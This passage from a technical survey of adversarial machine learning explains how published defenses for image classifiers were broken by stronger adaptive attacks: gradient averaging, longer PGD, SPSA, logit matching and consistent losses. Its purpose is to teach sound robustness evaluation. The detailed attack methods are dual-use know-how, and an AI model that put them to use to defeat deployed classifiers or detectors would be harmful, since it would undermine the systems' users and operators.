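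and averages the network's predictions over many such blends. With $\lambda = 0.6$, blending shrinks an adversarial perturbation by 40%. It also superimposes the perturbation on a different picture each time, which Pang and colleagues expected to spoil an attack designed for $x$ alone. However, blending shrinks $x$ by 40% as well, so the perturbation is no smaller relative to the original picture.

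Their strongest base model, which already used a form of adversarial training, kept 42.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Blending raised this to 63.3% against an oblivious attack and about 57% against their adaptive attack. The small difference between the last two figures made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious, because an attacker who knows about a defense should do much better than one who doesn't.

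The adaptive attack averaged perturbations when it should have averaged gradients. Pang and colleagues had noticed that PGD clips pixels to the valid range differently for each blend, so they computed a complete perturbation for each blend and averaged the results. In the earlier example, a single gradient has the right sign 58% of the time. If each perturbation were one full step, it would change a pixel by either +8/255 or −8/255, and the average over many perturbations would be only about 1.3/255, a sixth of the budget. Averaging the gradients before taking the sign uses the full 8/255, nearly always in the right direction.

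Tramèr and colleagues differentiated through the whole blending step and drew new images to blend at each of 50 PGD steps. Because the defense averages its predictions over the blends, this gradient accounts for many draws. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the undefended base model. Pang and colleagues had measured the 42.5% on 1,000 images, so its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, and the 1.4-point difference could easily be chance.

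### ME-Net

*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, much as total variance minimization does. It treats the image as a matrix and looks for a simple matrix that fits the surviving pixels. Natural images have enough large-scale structure to make this possible. For most CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five basic patterns, each the product of one column of numbers and one row, capture 90% of the image's energy (the sum of its squared pixel values). An adversarial perturbation is more local, so deletion and reconstruction should destroy it. The network trains on ten differently masked versions of every image and sees one reconstruction, from one random mask, at test time.

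ME-Net kept between 87% and 94% accuracy under several black-box attacks on CIFAR-10. Some of these attacks send the model many slightly different images and compare its outputs. Tramèr and colleagues note that such attacks work badly against randomized models. Random changes in the outputs can easily hide the small differences they look for.

For white-box attacks, Yang and colleagues used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in. They restarted the attack several times but used only one mask at each step. Restarting lets an attacker keep the best result, but it doesn't reduce the noise in each search. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this attack on a model without adversarial training and measured 35% accuracy. When they averaged the gradient over 40 masks at every step, accuracy fell to 15%. The accuracy of a second model with a different reconstruction algorithm fell to 13%.

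Tramèr and colleagues then looked into why the attack stopped at 15%. The defended model sometimes misclassified an image because it had drawn a bad mask, and they suspected that this instability made reliable adversarial examples harder to find. The identity function was also a poorer approximation than expected, because the reconstruction barely filled in the missing pixels. But when they applied BPDA to the reconstruction alone and computed exact gradients through the mask, the attack got slightly worse.

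Tramèr and colleagues also attacked the classifier by itself, without masking or reconstruction. Its accuracy never fell below 10% at 8/255, whereas an ordinary network drops to about 0%. Its gradients also formed interpretable patterns, like those of adversarially trained networks. Training on masked and reconstructed images had apparently taught the network to rely less on fragile details, which is partly what Yang and colleagues had intended. The modest robustness that remained therefore seems to come mostly from the more varied training that masking provided, not from the random mask at test time. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether a stronger attack could break the classifier too.

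### What randomness can add

An attacker who does not know the random draw is restricted, because an adversarial example has to work for most draws at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, so if the perturbation size is capped, some images might have no adversarial example that works reliably. This effect was too small to matter for Xie's resizing and padding, since the attack succeeded on every image even under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

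The protection is also weaker if the attacker can try more than once. An example that fools the model on 20% of runs has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A defender can average many runs to make the model more accurate and its answers steadier, but this removes most of the randomness. Stochastic activation pruning gives nearly the same output every time when 100 runs are averaged, so the attacker faces an almost fixed model whose gradient is hard to estimate.

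Randomness also causes errors without an attack. Accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images fell from 89.8% to 83.3% with stochastic activation pruning and from 89.7% to 84.2% with mixup inference. Resizing and padding lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the network.

A fair way to test what randomness adds is to attack the randomized model with averaged gradients and compare its accuracy with that of a similar model without randomness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues did this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) for parametric noise injection, a 2019 defense that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns how much noise to use. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Under ordinary PGD, noise in the weights appeared to raise accuracy from 65.44% to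 70.26%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy was 62.70%, below that of the network without noise.

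## Attacks that stalled before finding the worst input

An attack can fail even on a model that has exact gradients and no randomness. It may take too few steps, use the wrong step size or start from an unlucky point, or rounding may reduce its gradient to zero. The tester then overestimates the model's robust accuracy because the search missed inputs that the model misclassifies.

From its starting point, PGD changes the image in small steps that increase the model's loss, while staying within the allowed budget. On an undefended network the loss rises fairly evenly, and a few steps are usually enough to cause a misclassification. Some defenses create many small local maxima in the loss. An attack that reaches the nearest one will stop there, even if a much higher maximum, where the model misclassifies the image, lies elsewhere within the budget.

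### Ten short steps against an ensemble

Pang and colleagues, who also proposed mixup inference, published a defense called Ensemble Diversity in 2019. It combines the predictions of several networks. Because adversarial examples tend to transfer between similar networks, they trained the networks to disagree about which wrong answers are plausible. For a training image $x$ with label $y$, they minimized

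$$\sum_m L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_m(x), y\big) \;-\; \alpha\, H\big(f(x)\big) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{Vol}^2 ,$$

where $f_m(x)$ holds the class probabilities from network $m$ and $f(x)$ is the combined prediction. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of each network. The entropy $H$ is high when the combined prediction is spread over several classes. To compute $\mathrm{Vol}$, one takes each network's probabilities for the wrong classes, scales them to length 1 and measures the volume that these vectors span. With two networks the volume is an area. It is 0 if both networks divide their doubt among the wrong classes in the same proportions, and 1 if one puts all its doubt on "dog" and the other puts all of it on "truck".

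Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in this formula that would hide gradients, so they expected ordinary attacks to work. Yet at a budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, the defense paper reported 30.4% robust accuracy for the ensemble, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model. The paper tested many attacks, but three were close variants of PGD, and when one of these fails, the others usually fail too.

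The three attacks took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. An attack that starts at the original image can therefore move a pixel to its limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction. PGD starts at a random point, so about half the pixels begin more than a full budget away from the limit they should reach, and ten steps cannot take them there. This may explain why, in the paper's results, PGD often did worse than a version of the attack that starts from the original image.

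Tramèr and colleagues took the released networks and attacked them at a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one, improving the search a little at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As published (10 steps) | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Boundary-following attack on the remaining images | 5% |
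| The same attack, repeated a few times | 0% |

The largest single drop in accuracy came from changing the step size, which later standard attacks choose automatically. Adversarial examples existed for every image, but PGD made no further progress after 250 steps and left accuracy at 10%. A tester who saw accuracy level off there could reasonably have concluded that the attack had converged, as PGD had.

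The boundary-following attack, by Brendel and colleagues, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, well outside the budget, and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. PGD instead starts near the original and moves outwards. Tramèr and colleagues started the boundary-following attack from images that PGD had made with a budget of 0.15, fifteen times the allowed 0.01. In twenty steps, it brought some of them within 0.01 of the original image. Local peaks near the original had stopped PGD, but they matter less to an attack that starts farther away.

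### Adversarial logit pairing

A longer search also undid a defense for ImageNet, where adversarial training is expensive and its first results were poor. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported that their method raised accuracy under white-box PGD attacks from 1.5% to 27.9%. The budget was 16/255, and the attacks were targeted. Their method trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version $x'$:

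$$L(x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(Z(x), Z(x')\big),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two sets of logits and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. They also proposed two cheaper methods that need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of two randomly chosen natural images similar, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits directly. Both seemed to add robustness, which was surprising for clean pairing because the two images often show different things.

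Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a model that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. That code ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 significantly lowered accuracy. Their own standard PGD attack, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model output the attacker's chosen wrong label for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

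Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images and found that it was sometimes bumpier for the defended network than for an ordinary one, and lower close to the image. Attacks on the defended network needed more steps to converge, but with perturbations of up to 16/255, they still reduced both networks to roughly 0% accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that the training differed from standard adversarial training in two ways. It applied the ordinary loss to natural images, whereas standard adversarial training minimizes the loss on adversarial ones. It also used targeted adversarial examples, which are not necessarily the ones on which the model does worst. Kannan and colleagues had justified targeted attacks by citing Athalye and colleagues, who recommend them for attacks on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this advice was for people attacking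 defenses, not for those proposing them.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result privately, but said that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released and were still investigating. The 0.6% therefore shows that the released model fails, but outsiders could not test the models behind the 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues also mainly recommended a different version from the one they released, which trains on a mixture of natural and adversarial images.

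In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested that version too. They trained most of the models themselves and attacked each with several combinations of step size, number of steps and number of random starts. An image counted as correctly classified only if the model got it right after every start. The table shows accuracy under three of the attacks. The budget was 76.5 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale for MNIST, and 16 for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

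| Dataset and model | Default PGD, one start | More and longer steps, one start | The same, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
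| Tiny ImageNet, released adversarial pairing model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55. The stronger one took 200 steps of 50, each large enough to move a pixel a third of the way across its allowed range. Steps this large pass over small peaks in the loss that trap a search with smaller steps. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing appeared to beat adversarial training by 11 percentage points under the default settings but was 5 points behind under the strongest attack, so a weak attack can even rank two defenses in the wrong order.

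The results in the last MNIST column required 10,000 random starts per image. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of every start for a few images, and on some of them only a small share of the starts reached a high loss. If one start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, ten starts will find one about 1% of the time, while 10,000 will almost always find one. Keeping the best of many attempts is fair because these models are deterministic, so a model that misclassifies an image once will misclassify it every time.

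Adversarial logit pairing did better than the two methods that needed little computation. When models were trained on the recommended mixture of natural and adversarial images, adding it raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. When every training image was adversarial, it changed accuracy by −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points, respectively. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so the last difference amounts to two images. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the method may add some robustness, but much less than claimed. They left open whether even this gain came from a loss surface that was harder to search.

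Other researchers later argued in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) that the pairing term instead works largely as a penalty on the size of the logits. Adversarial training already pushes the logits of the adversarial image towards the right class, and its loss is typically about ten times as large as the pairing term. A network can also reduce the pairing term without treating the two images more alike. Halving all its logits halves the distance between the two images' logits without changing any predicted label.

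### A weak attack as a stand-in for the worst case

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave this problem a general form. They call the gap between the measured result under some attack $A$ and the true worst case the model's obscurity to that attack. Measured in accuracy, it is

$$\text{obscurity}(A) = \Pr\big[f(A(x)) = y\big] - R(\varepsilon).$$

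The exact gap between the reported accuracy and the true robust accuracy, $R(\varepsilon)$, is unknown because $R(\varepsilon)$ is unknown, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on the gap. Ensemble Diversity reported 48% accuracy under a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack reduced this to 0%, a gap of 48 percentage points.

The gap is especially misleading when designers use the measured value to choose between defenses. The measured value rises whether a change removes adversarial examples or only defeats the attack. Changes of the second kind are usually easier to find, so trial and error tends to select them. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest asking, before any experiment, whether the planned attack would find adversarial examples if they existed. Designers can often answer this from the structure of the defense alone. For example, plain gradient descent will stall against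 a defense that begins by rounding its input, because the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere.

To measure obscurity in such cases, they used an attack that needs no gradient formula, only the model's outputs. SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, is an optimization method that James Spall published in 1992. The attack draws random patterns $v_1, \dots, v_n$, each consisting of +1 or −1 for every pixel value, and estimates the gradient of its objective $J$ as

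$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{J(x+\delta v_i) - J(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\; v_i .$$

The attack then takes a step, returns to the allowed region and draws new patterns. In a two-pixel image, for example, the objective might rise by 3 per unit of the first pixel and by 1 per unit of the second. The pattern (+1, +1) then gives a slope of 4 and the estimate (4, 4), while (+1, −1) gives a slope of 2 and the estimate (2, −2). Their average is (3, 1), the correct gradient. A real image has thousands of pixel values, and each one adds noise to the estimates for all the others, so the attack needs a large number of patterns.

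Measuring the slope of the loss over a finite distance $\delta$ can guide an attacker better than the exact gradient, even where that gradient exists. Suppose that the loss along some direction is $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, a steady climb with small ripples. The ripples never change the loss by more than 0.01, but they dominate its derivative, which swings between −9 and 11. The derivative is negative at 47% of points, and an attacker who follows it there goes the wrong way. Measuring the slope between two points 0.1 apart gives a value between 0.8 and 1.2 everywhere.

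Uesato and colleagues attacked several of the preprocessing defenses from ICLR 2018 and the NIPS competition. With SPSA, they reduced accuracy under JPEG compression from 15% to 0% on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255, and under PixelDefend from 75% to 10% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Athalye and colleagues, working at the same time, got 9% for PixelDefend with BPDA. The two groups used different attacks on different implementations, so their close agreement is unlikely to be an accident of either method.

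Uesato and colleagues also removed one reason for trusting PixelDefend. Song and colleagues had found that gradient descent could not reliably make an image more probable under PixelCNN, but it worked when Uesato and colleagues used a version of the model that treats pixel values as continuous. They then attacked a detector that rejects improbable images. The detector caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples while flagging 1% of natural images, but it caught none after they added the image's probability to the attack's objective. The model assigned these adversarial images higher probabilities than the natural images they came from.

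Uesato and colleagues used gradients when a defense had them. Ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of Liao and colleagues' denoiser from 75% to 0% with a budget of 2/255, half of what Athalye and Carlini used. Against Xie and colleagues' defense, they sampled gradients over random resizings and paddings, which reduced its accuracy from 36% to 1%.

On an adversarially trained network, by contrast, PGD reduced accuracy to 47% and SPSA to 51%, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. If misleading gradients had kept PGD from finding adversarial examples, SPSA should have found many more. Uesato and colleagues called this evidence far from conclusive, but it helped to establish gradient-free attacks as a check on new defenses. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019), for example, uses SPSA to test whether its model's robustness comes from obfuscated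 gradients.

Passing this check proves little, because SPSA is also a local search and can stop at a local maximum. When Mosbach and colleagues ran it from one starting point on the MNIST network with logit squeezing, the network kept 54.1% accuracy. Tuned PGD reduced accuracy to 39.0% with one starting point and 5.0% with many. SPSA did worse even though it evaluated the model well over a million times per image.

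### A network built to have useless gradients

Most designers who broke gradient descent did so by accident. Xiao and colleagues did it on purpose in 2020 with a defense called k-Winners-Take-All. Between its layers, an ordinary network applies a simple function that sets negative values to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The defense replaces it with

$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } \mathbf{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

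In the strongest version, $k$ is 10% of the layer's size, so a layer with ten values keeps only the largest. If the top two are 0.80 and 0.79, a tiny change to the image can reverse their order. The next layer then receives its input from a different unit with different outgoing weights, and the output jumps. With thousands of units in many layers, such reversals are frequent. Between them the gradient is exact, but it holds only for a very small range of inputs.

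Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a defended network trained in the ordinary way, where an undefended network would score close to zero. They ran gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and transfer attacks from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. According to Tramèr and colleagues, transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, because two networks with the same architecture can still differ a lot internally. Such attacks therefore cannot refute a claim of 13% accuracy. Even an attack that uses only the model's final label can do as well as one with gradients if it runs until it converges.

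Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, but the extra steps didn't help this time. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then moved away from an image in a random direction and plotted the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Within a change of 0.1% to the input, the gap repeatedly jumped to a new level and stayed roughly constant until the next jump.

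Their final attack smoothed out the landscape. At each step it added random noise $\delta_i$ to the current image 20,000 times, with a standard deviation equal to the whole budget, and averaged the gradients at those points. Apart from a constant factor, this is

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \nabla_x L\big(f(x+\delta_i), y\big), \qquad M = 20{,}000 .$$

The calculation resembles EOT, but the attacker supplies the randomness because the defense has none. Averaging gradients still misses the jumps, which can be detected only from differences in the loss, but it preserves any slope the patches share. After 100 steps, or two million gradients per image, accuracy was 0%, and adversarial training did not make the defense robust.

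### Gradients lost in arithmetic

Rounding hid the gradients in defensive distillation, and a more elaborate defense from 2019 had the same kind of error. Verma and Swami based this defense on error-correcting codes, which protect messages by adding redundant digits. They gave every class a codeword, a row of zeros and ones, and trained one network for each digit. If the third digit is 1 for cats and ships and 0 for the other classes, the third network has to separate cats and ships from everything else. Ten classes need at least four digits, and extra digits make the codewords differ more. The defense picks the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' outputs, so an attacker should have to fool several networks trained on different tasks.

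Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure cannot be the defense's true robustness. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every picture the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every picture the same label, which is correct 10% of the time because the ten classes are equally common. Verma and Swami cited the steep fall of the accuracy curve as evidence that their defense did not mask gradients, but Tramèr and colleagues saw evidence of masking in the same curve because it did not reach zero.

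They found the likely cause in the code. Each network ended in a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns its output $z$ into a number between 0 and 1. The program then took the logarithm of the combined result and passed it to a softmax, and the cross-entropy loss took another logarithm. In exact arithmetic the first logarithm would be harmless, because the softmax exponentiates its inputs and so undoes it. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the sigmoid of −110 is stored as exactly 0. The derivative of its logarithm should be 1 there, but computing it step by step means multiplying 1/0 by 0, which is undefined. When $z$ is large and positive, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 and its gradient becomes 0.

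Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the logarithm from the model they attacked and replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss on the logits. This alone brought accuracy below 20%. To find the remaining examples, they changed the search in three ways:

1. They ran a separate targeted attack for each of the nine wrong labels, since an untargeted attack may commit itself to one wrong class and get stuck.
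2. They repeated each of these attacks from five random starting points.
3. They accepted a success at any of the 100 steps, even if a later step undid it.

Together these changes amount to as many as 4,500 steps per image, and they reduced accuracy to under 5%.

EMPIR, a defense that Sen and colleagues published in 2020, also combines networks and deliberately uses coarse arithmetic. One of its three networks has full precision. The other two store the values passed between layers in two bits, which allows only four values. One of them stores its weights in four bits and the other in two. The ensemble outputs the majority vote. Sen and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps with a budget of 0.1 and reported 13.5% accuracy. They did not design an attack specifically for EMPIR, although their code already used BPDA-style gradients for the rounding.

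Tramèr and colleagues averaged the class probabilities of the three networks, made sure the gradient passed through all of them correctly, and ran PGD for 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss of the average. At a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the original, accuracy fell to 1.5%. They did not test how much of the improvement came from the extra steps and how much from the gradients. They also knew that their objective did not quite match the defense, because two networks can outvote the third while the average still favours the correct class. They had planned to look for a better objective if this one failed, but it worked well enough.

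## Attacks that optimized the wrong objective

An attack can fail because the loss it maximizes does not match the attacker's goal. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a more successful attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search may return an image that the defense handles correctly.

Suppose a defense has one detector for each class and outputs the class whose detector scores highest. To attack a picture of a cat, an attacker might maximize the highest score among the wrong classes. The table compares two images, A and B, both within the perturbation budget.

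| Image | Cat score | Dog score | Truck score | Highest wrong score | Highest wrong score minus cat score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | Cat |
| A | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 | −3 | Cat |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Dog |

Image A raises every score by 5, which raises the attacker's loss from 1 to 6 but leaves the prediction unchanged. Image B fools the defense but has a loss of only 2, so a perfect search would return A and the tester would record a failed attack. The highest wrong score minus the cat score is a consistent loss, because it is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong.

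Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) used the first of these losses to test one version of their defense in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*. An inconsistent loss can still work, as it did when Tramèr's group averaged the probabilities of EMPIR's three networks. The mismatch is a problem when the attack fails and the tester mistakes the failure for robustness.

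### Noise and confidence in The Odds Are Odd

If someone adds random noise to a natural image, the classifier's logits usually change little. When Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, added noise to standard adversarial examples, the logits tended to move back towards the true class. They built a detector on this difference. Let $c$ be the class that the network predicts for $x$, and let $i$ be any other class. The detector draws random noise $\delta$ many times and computes the average

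$$T_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_c\big) - \big(Z(x)_i - Z(x)_c\big)\Big].$$

This value is how much class $i$ gains on the predicted class under noise. The detector standardizes it using natural images and rejects $x$ if the result exceeds a threshold for any class $i$.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the detector flagged 99.1% of PGD examples and only 0.2% of natural images. Because the defense relies on random noise, Roth and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack using EOT, which averaged the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step. The detector still flagged 71.4% of these examples, with 4.5% false positives. They also tried computing gradients through the test itself, but found that averaging worked better.

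Tramèr and colleagues looked for the reason by rearranging the statistic into two parts:

$$T_i(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_c\big]}_{\text{sensitivity to noise}} + \underbrace{Z(x)_c - Z(x)_i}_{\text{confidence}} .$$

The first part is the predicted class's lead with noise, negated, and the second is its lead without noise, so $T_i$ is the amount of lead that the noise removes. The following table uses invented numbers and a detector that rejects any image whose lead falls by more than 3.

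| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | $T_i$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 8 | 7 | 1 | Accepted |
| Carlini-Wagner example | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 | Rejected |
| PGD example | 40 | 25 | 15 | Rejected |
| PGD example with noise averaging | 40 | 34 | 6 | Rejected |

Carlini-Wagner examples lie just past the boundary between two classes, so noise easily pushes them back. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which makes the network far more confident than it is on natural images. Noise can reduce this higher confidence by a larger amount. Roth's measurements fit this account, since PGD examples lay an average distance of 0.37 from the nearest boundary and natural images only 0.27. An attacker who averages over noise makes the wrong label more stable but still maximizes confidence, which the detector penalizes.

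An attacker therefore needs an image that looks ordinary in both respects, and any natural image of another class provides a model. Tramèr's group picked a natural image $x_t$ from a wrong class $t$ and used PGD to minimize

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

Matching the logits fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the examples when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it combined ten kinds. Tramèr's group then applied EOT to the same objective, so that the logits also matched under noise. The detector caught none of these examples, even though it rejects some natural images by mistake. Roth's attack had also used EOT, but with a loss that rewarded excess confidence.

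### Matching another image's features

Copying the logits of a natural image is a special case of feature matching, which Sabour and colleagues introduced in 2016. The attacker chooses a layer of the network and makes its values for $x'$ resemble those for a natural image from another class. Everything the network computes after that layer depends only on those values, so an exact match gives $x'$ the same predicted label as the natural image, and the same detection score if the score is computed from those values. The attacker therefore does not need a separate loss term for each detection rule.

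Feature matching cannot hide differences that arise before the chosen layer. Roth's detector adds noise to the pixels, so two images with identical logits can have different logits once the noise is added. This is probably why the detector still caught some examples whose logits had been matched without noise. An exact match may also be impossible within the perturbation budget, and a closer match does not always make the attack more successful. But if the defense depends only on the matched features, the attacker knows that a perfect match would succeed.

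Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found almost the same attack. Instead of copying one image, they averaged the logits of many natural images that the network assigns to class $t$. They computed one average $h_t$ for clean images and another, $h'_t$, for noisy ones, and minimized

$$\tfrac14\,\|Z(x') - h_t\|_2 + \tfrac34\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\,\|Z(x'+\delta) - h'_t\|_2 .$$

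At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught between 55% and 99.9% of ordinary adversarial examples across four noise levels. When the attack averaged its usual loss over noise, the detector still caught between 49% and 88%. That loss pushed the target's logit to exceed the others by 50, so the examples probably kept the excess confidence that made PGD's examples detectable. The detector caught at most 2.2% of examples from the attack that copied average logits.

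Hosseini and colleagues then checked whether a better detector could use the same information by training a small neural network to recognize adversarial examples from their clean and noisy logits. After training on examples from the copying attack, it caught 62.7% of new ones. When they added the network's loss to the attack, detection fell to 1.7%. They then retrained the detector against the updated attack for 25 rounds. The final version caught 83.1% of the original copying attacks, but only 2.9% of attacks adapted to it.

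They concluded that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their evidence, from one classifier and one small detector on CIFAR-10, makes this plausible but does not prove it. Tramèr and colleagues note that in adversarially trained networks, small perturbations can rarely reproduce the logits of an image from another class, so logit matching would probably fail if Roth's detector were added to such a network. They did not test how well this combination would work or whether a different attack could beat it.

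### Two tests that natural images pass

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, combined a noise test with a second test meant to catch the examples that evade it. The subtitle of their paper, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, refers to the fact that natural images lie close to the boundaries of other classes. An attack usually needs only a few steps to change their labels, although random noise rarely does. The detector therefore rejects an image in either of two cases:

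1. Gaussian noise changes its class probabilities too much.
2. A gradient attack needs too many steps to change its label. The detector runs one attack towards a chosen class and another towards any other class.

The two tests seem hard for an attacker to pass together. An example just past the boundary fails the noise test. The attacker can pass that test by moving the example deeper into the wrong class, but the example then takes too many steps to get out again and fails the other test. Yu and colleagues had confirmed that the noise test alone was easy to evade. Other researchers had broken an earlier defense by Cao and Gong that relied on a similar idea.

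To test the whole detector, they minimized a loss with four terms:

$$\lambda L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4 .$$

$L_1$ is low when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label. Its target swaps the probabilities of the right and wrong classes rather than setting the wrong class to 100%, so that the classifier's confidence is not suspiciously high. $L_2$ is the average change in the class probabilities under noise. $L_3$ is low if a single gradient step towards a random other class would nearly reach it, and $L_4$ is low if a single step away from the chosen label would change the classification. The weight $\lambda$ was 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10, which let $L_1$ dominate and kept the share of misclassified images close to 100%.

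A sum like this is an inconsistent objective because the detector applies each test separately. Suppose an example must keep each of the last three terms below 1 to pass. Values of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.5 add up to 1.7 and fail, while three values of 0.9 add up to 2.7 and pass. Minimizing the sum would favor the first example, even though it fails. Fixed weights on the terms can't rule this out, and three of the four terms had no adjustable weight.

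On ImageNet, with a large budget of 0.1, the detector caught at least 49% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 20%. Feature squeezing caught almost no similar attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector's lowest detection rate was 37%, and Yu and colleagues advised against using it there because natural CIFAR-10 images did not have the two properties to the same degree. During the attack, $L_2$ returned to its starting level while $L_3$ stayed too high, which they took as evidence that adversarial examples cannot meet both criteria.

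The plot shows only that this attack could not satisfy both criteria. Natural images pass both tests, so the criteria are compatible in general, but it remains open whether any images within the budget pass both. Yu's results with different learning rates, which control the size of the attack's steps, hint that some do. With the smallest learning rate, the noise test caught 59% of the cross-entropy attacks on ImageNet, and the count of steps towards a chosen class caught 21%. With the largest, the noise test caught 7% and the step count caught 72%. Raising the learning rate moved the examples from failing mainly the noise test to failing mainly the step count, so some examples in between might pass both.

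### The missing sign and a binary search

Tramèr and colleagues noticed a gap in the results for oblivious attacks on ImageNet. At a false positive rate of 10%, attacks with the cross-entropy loss evaded the detector 8.5% of the time and attacks with the Carlini-Wagner loss 32.2%, though the two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other. The group then found that PGD in the released code used the gradient itself instead of its sign. Cross-entropy gradients can be as large as 1 when the network is undecided and below $10^{-5}$ when it is confident, so without the sign operation a step can be 100,000 times shorter on one image than on another. Yu's group told Tramèr's group that it had left the sign out on purpose.

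The omission may explain only part of the gap for the attacks, since according to the paper they used Adam, which rescales gradients itself. It matters more in the detector, which counts PGD steps to estimate the distance to a boundary. If step length depends on confidence, the count measures confidence as well as distance. Yu and colleagues had run into this problem on CIFAR-10, where counting steps towards any other class caught no attacks. They explained that natural images also took many steps because the network was so confident on them. Tramèr's group thought that the defense would probably have been stronger with ordinary PGD.

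They did not try to repair the four-term loss. They first ran 100 steps of standard PGD to get a high-confidence adversarial example $x'$, and then looked at the straight line between it and the original image:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)\,x .$$

The line from the natural image ($\alpha = 0$) to the adversarial one ($\alpha = 1$) crosses the boundary into the wrong class. Images just past the boundary fail the noise test, and images far past it fail the step-count test. Tramèr's group expected many such lines to contain a point between these two regions where the image passes both tests.

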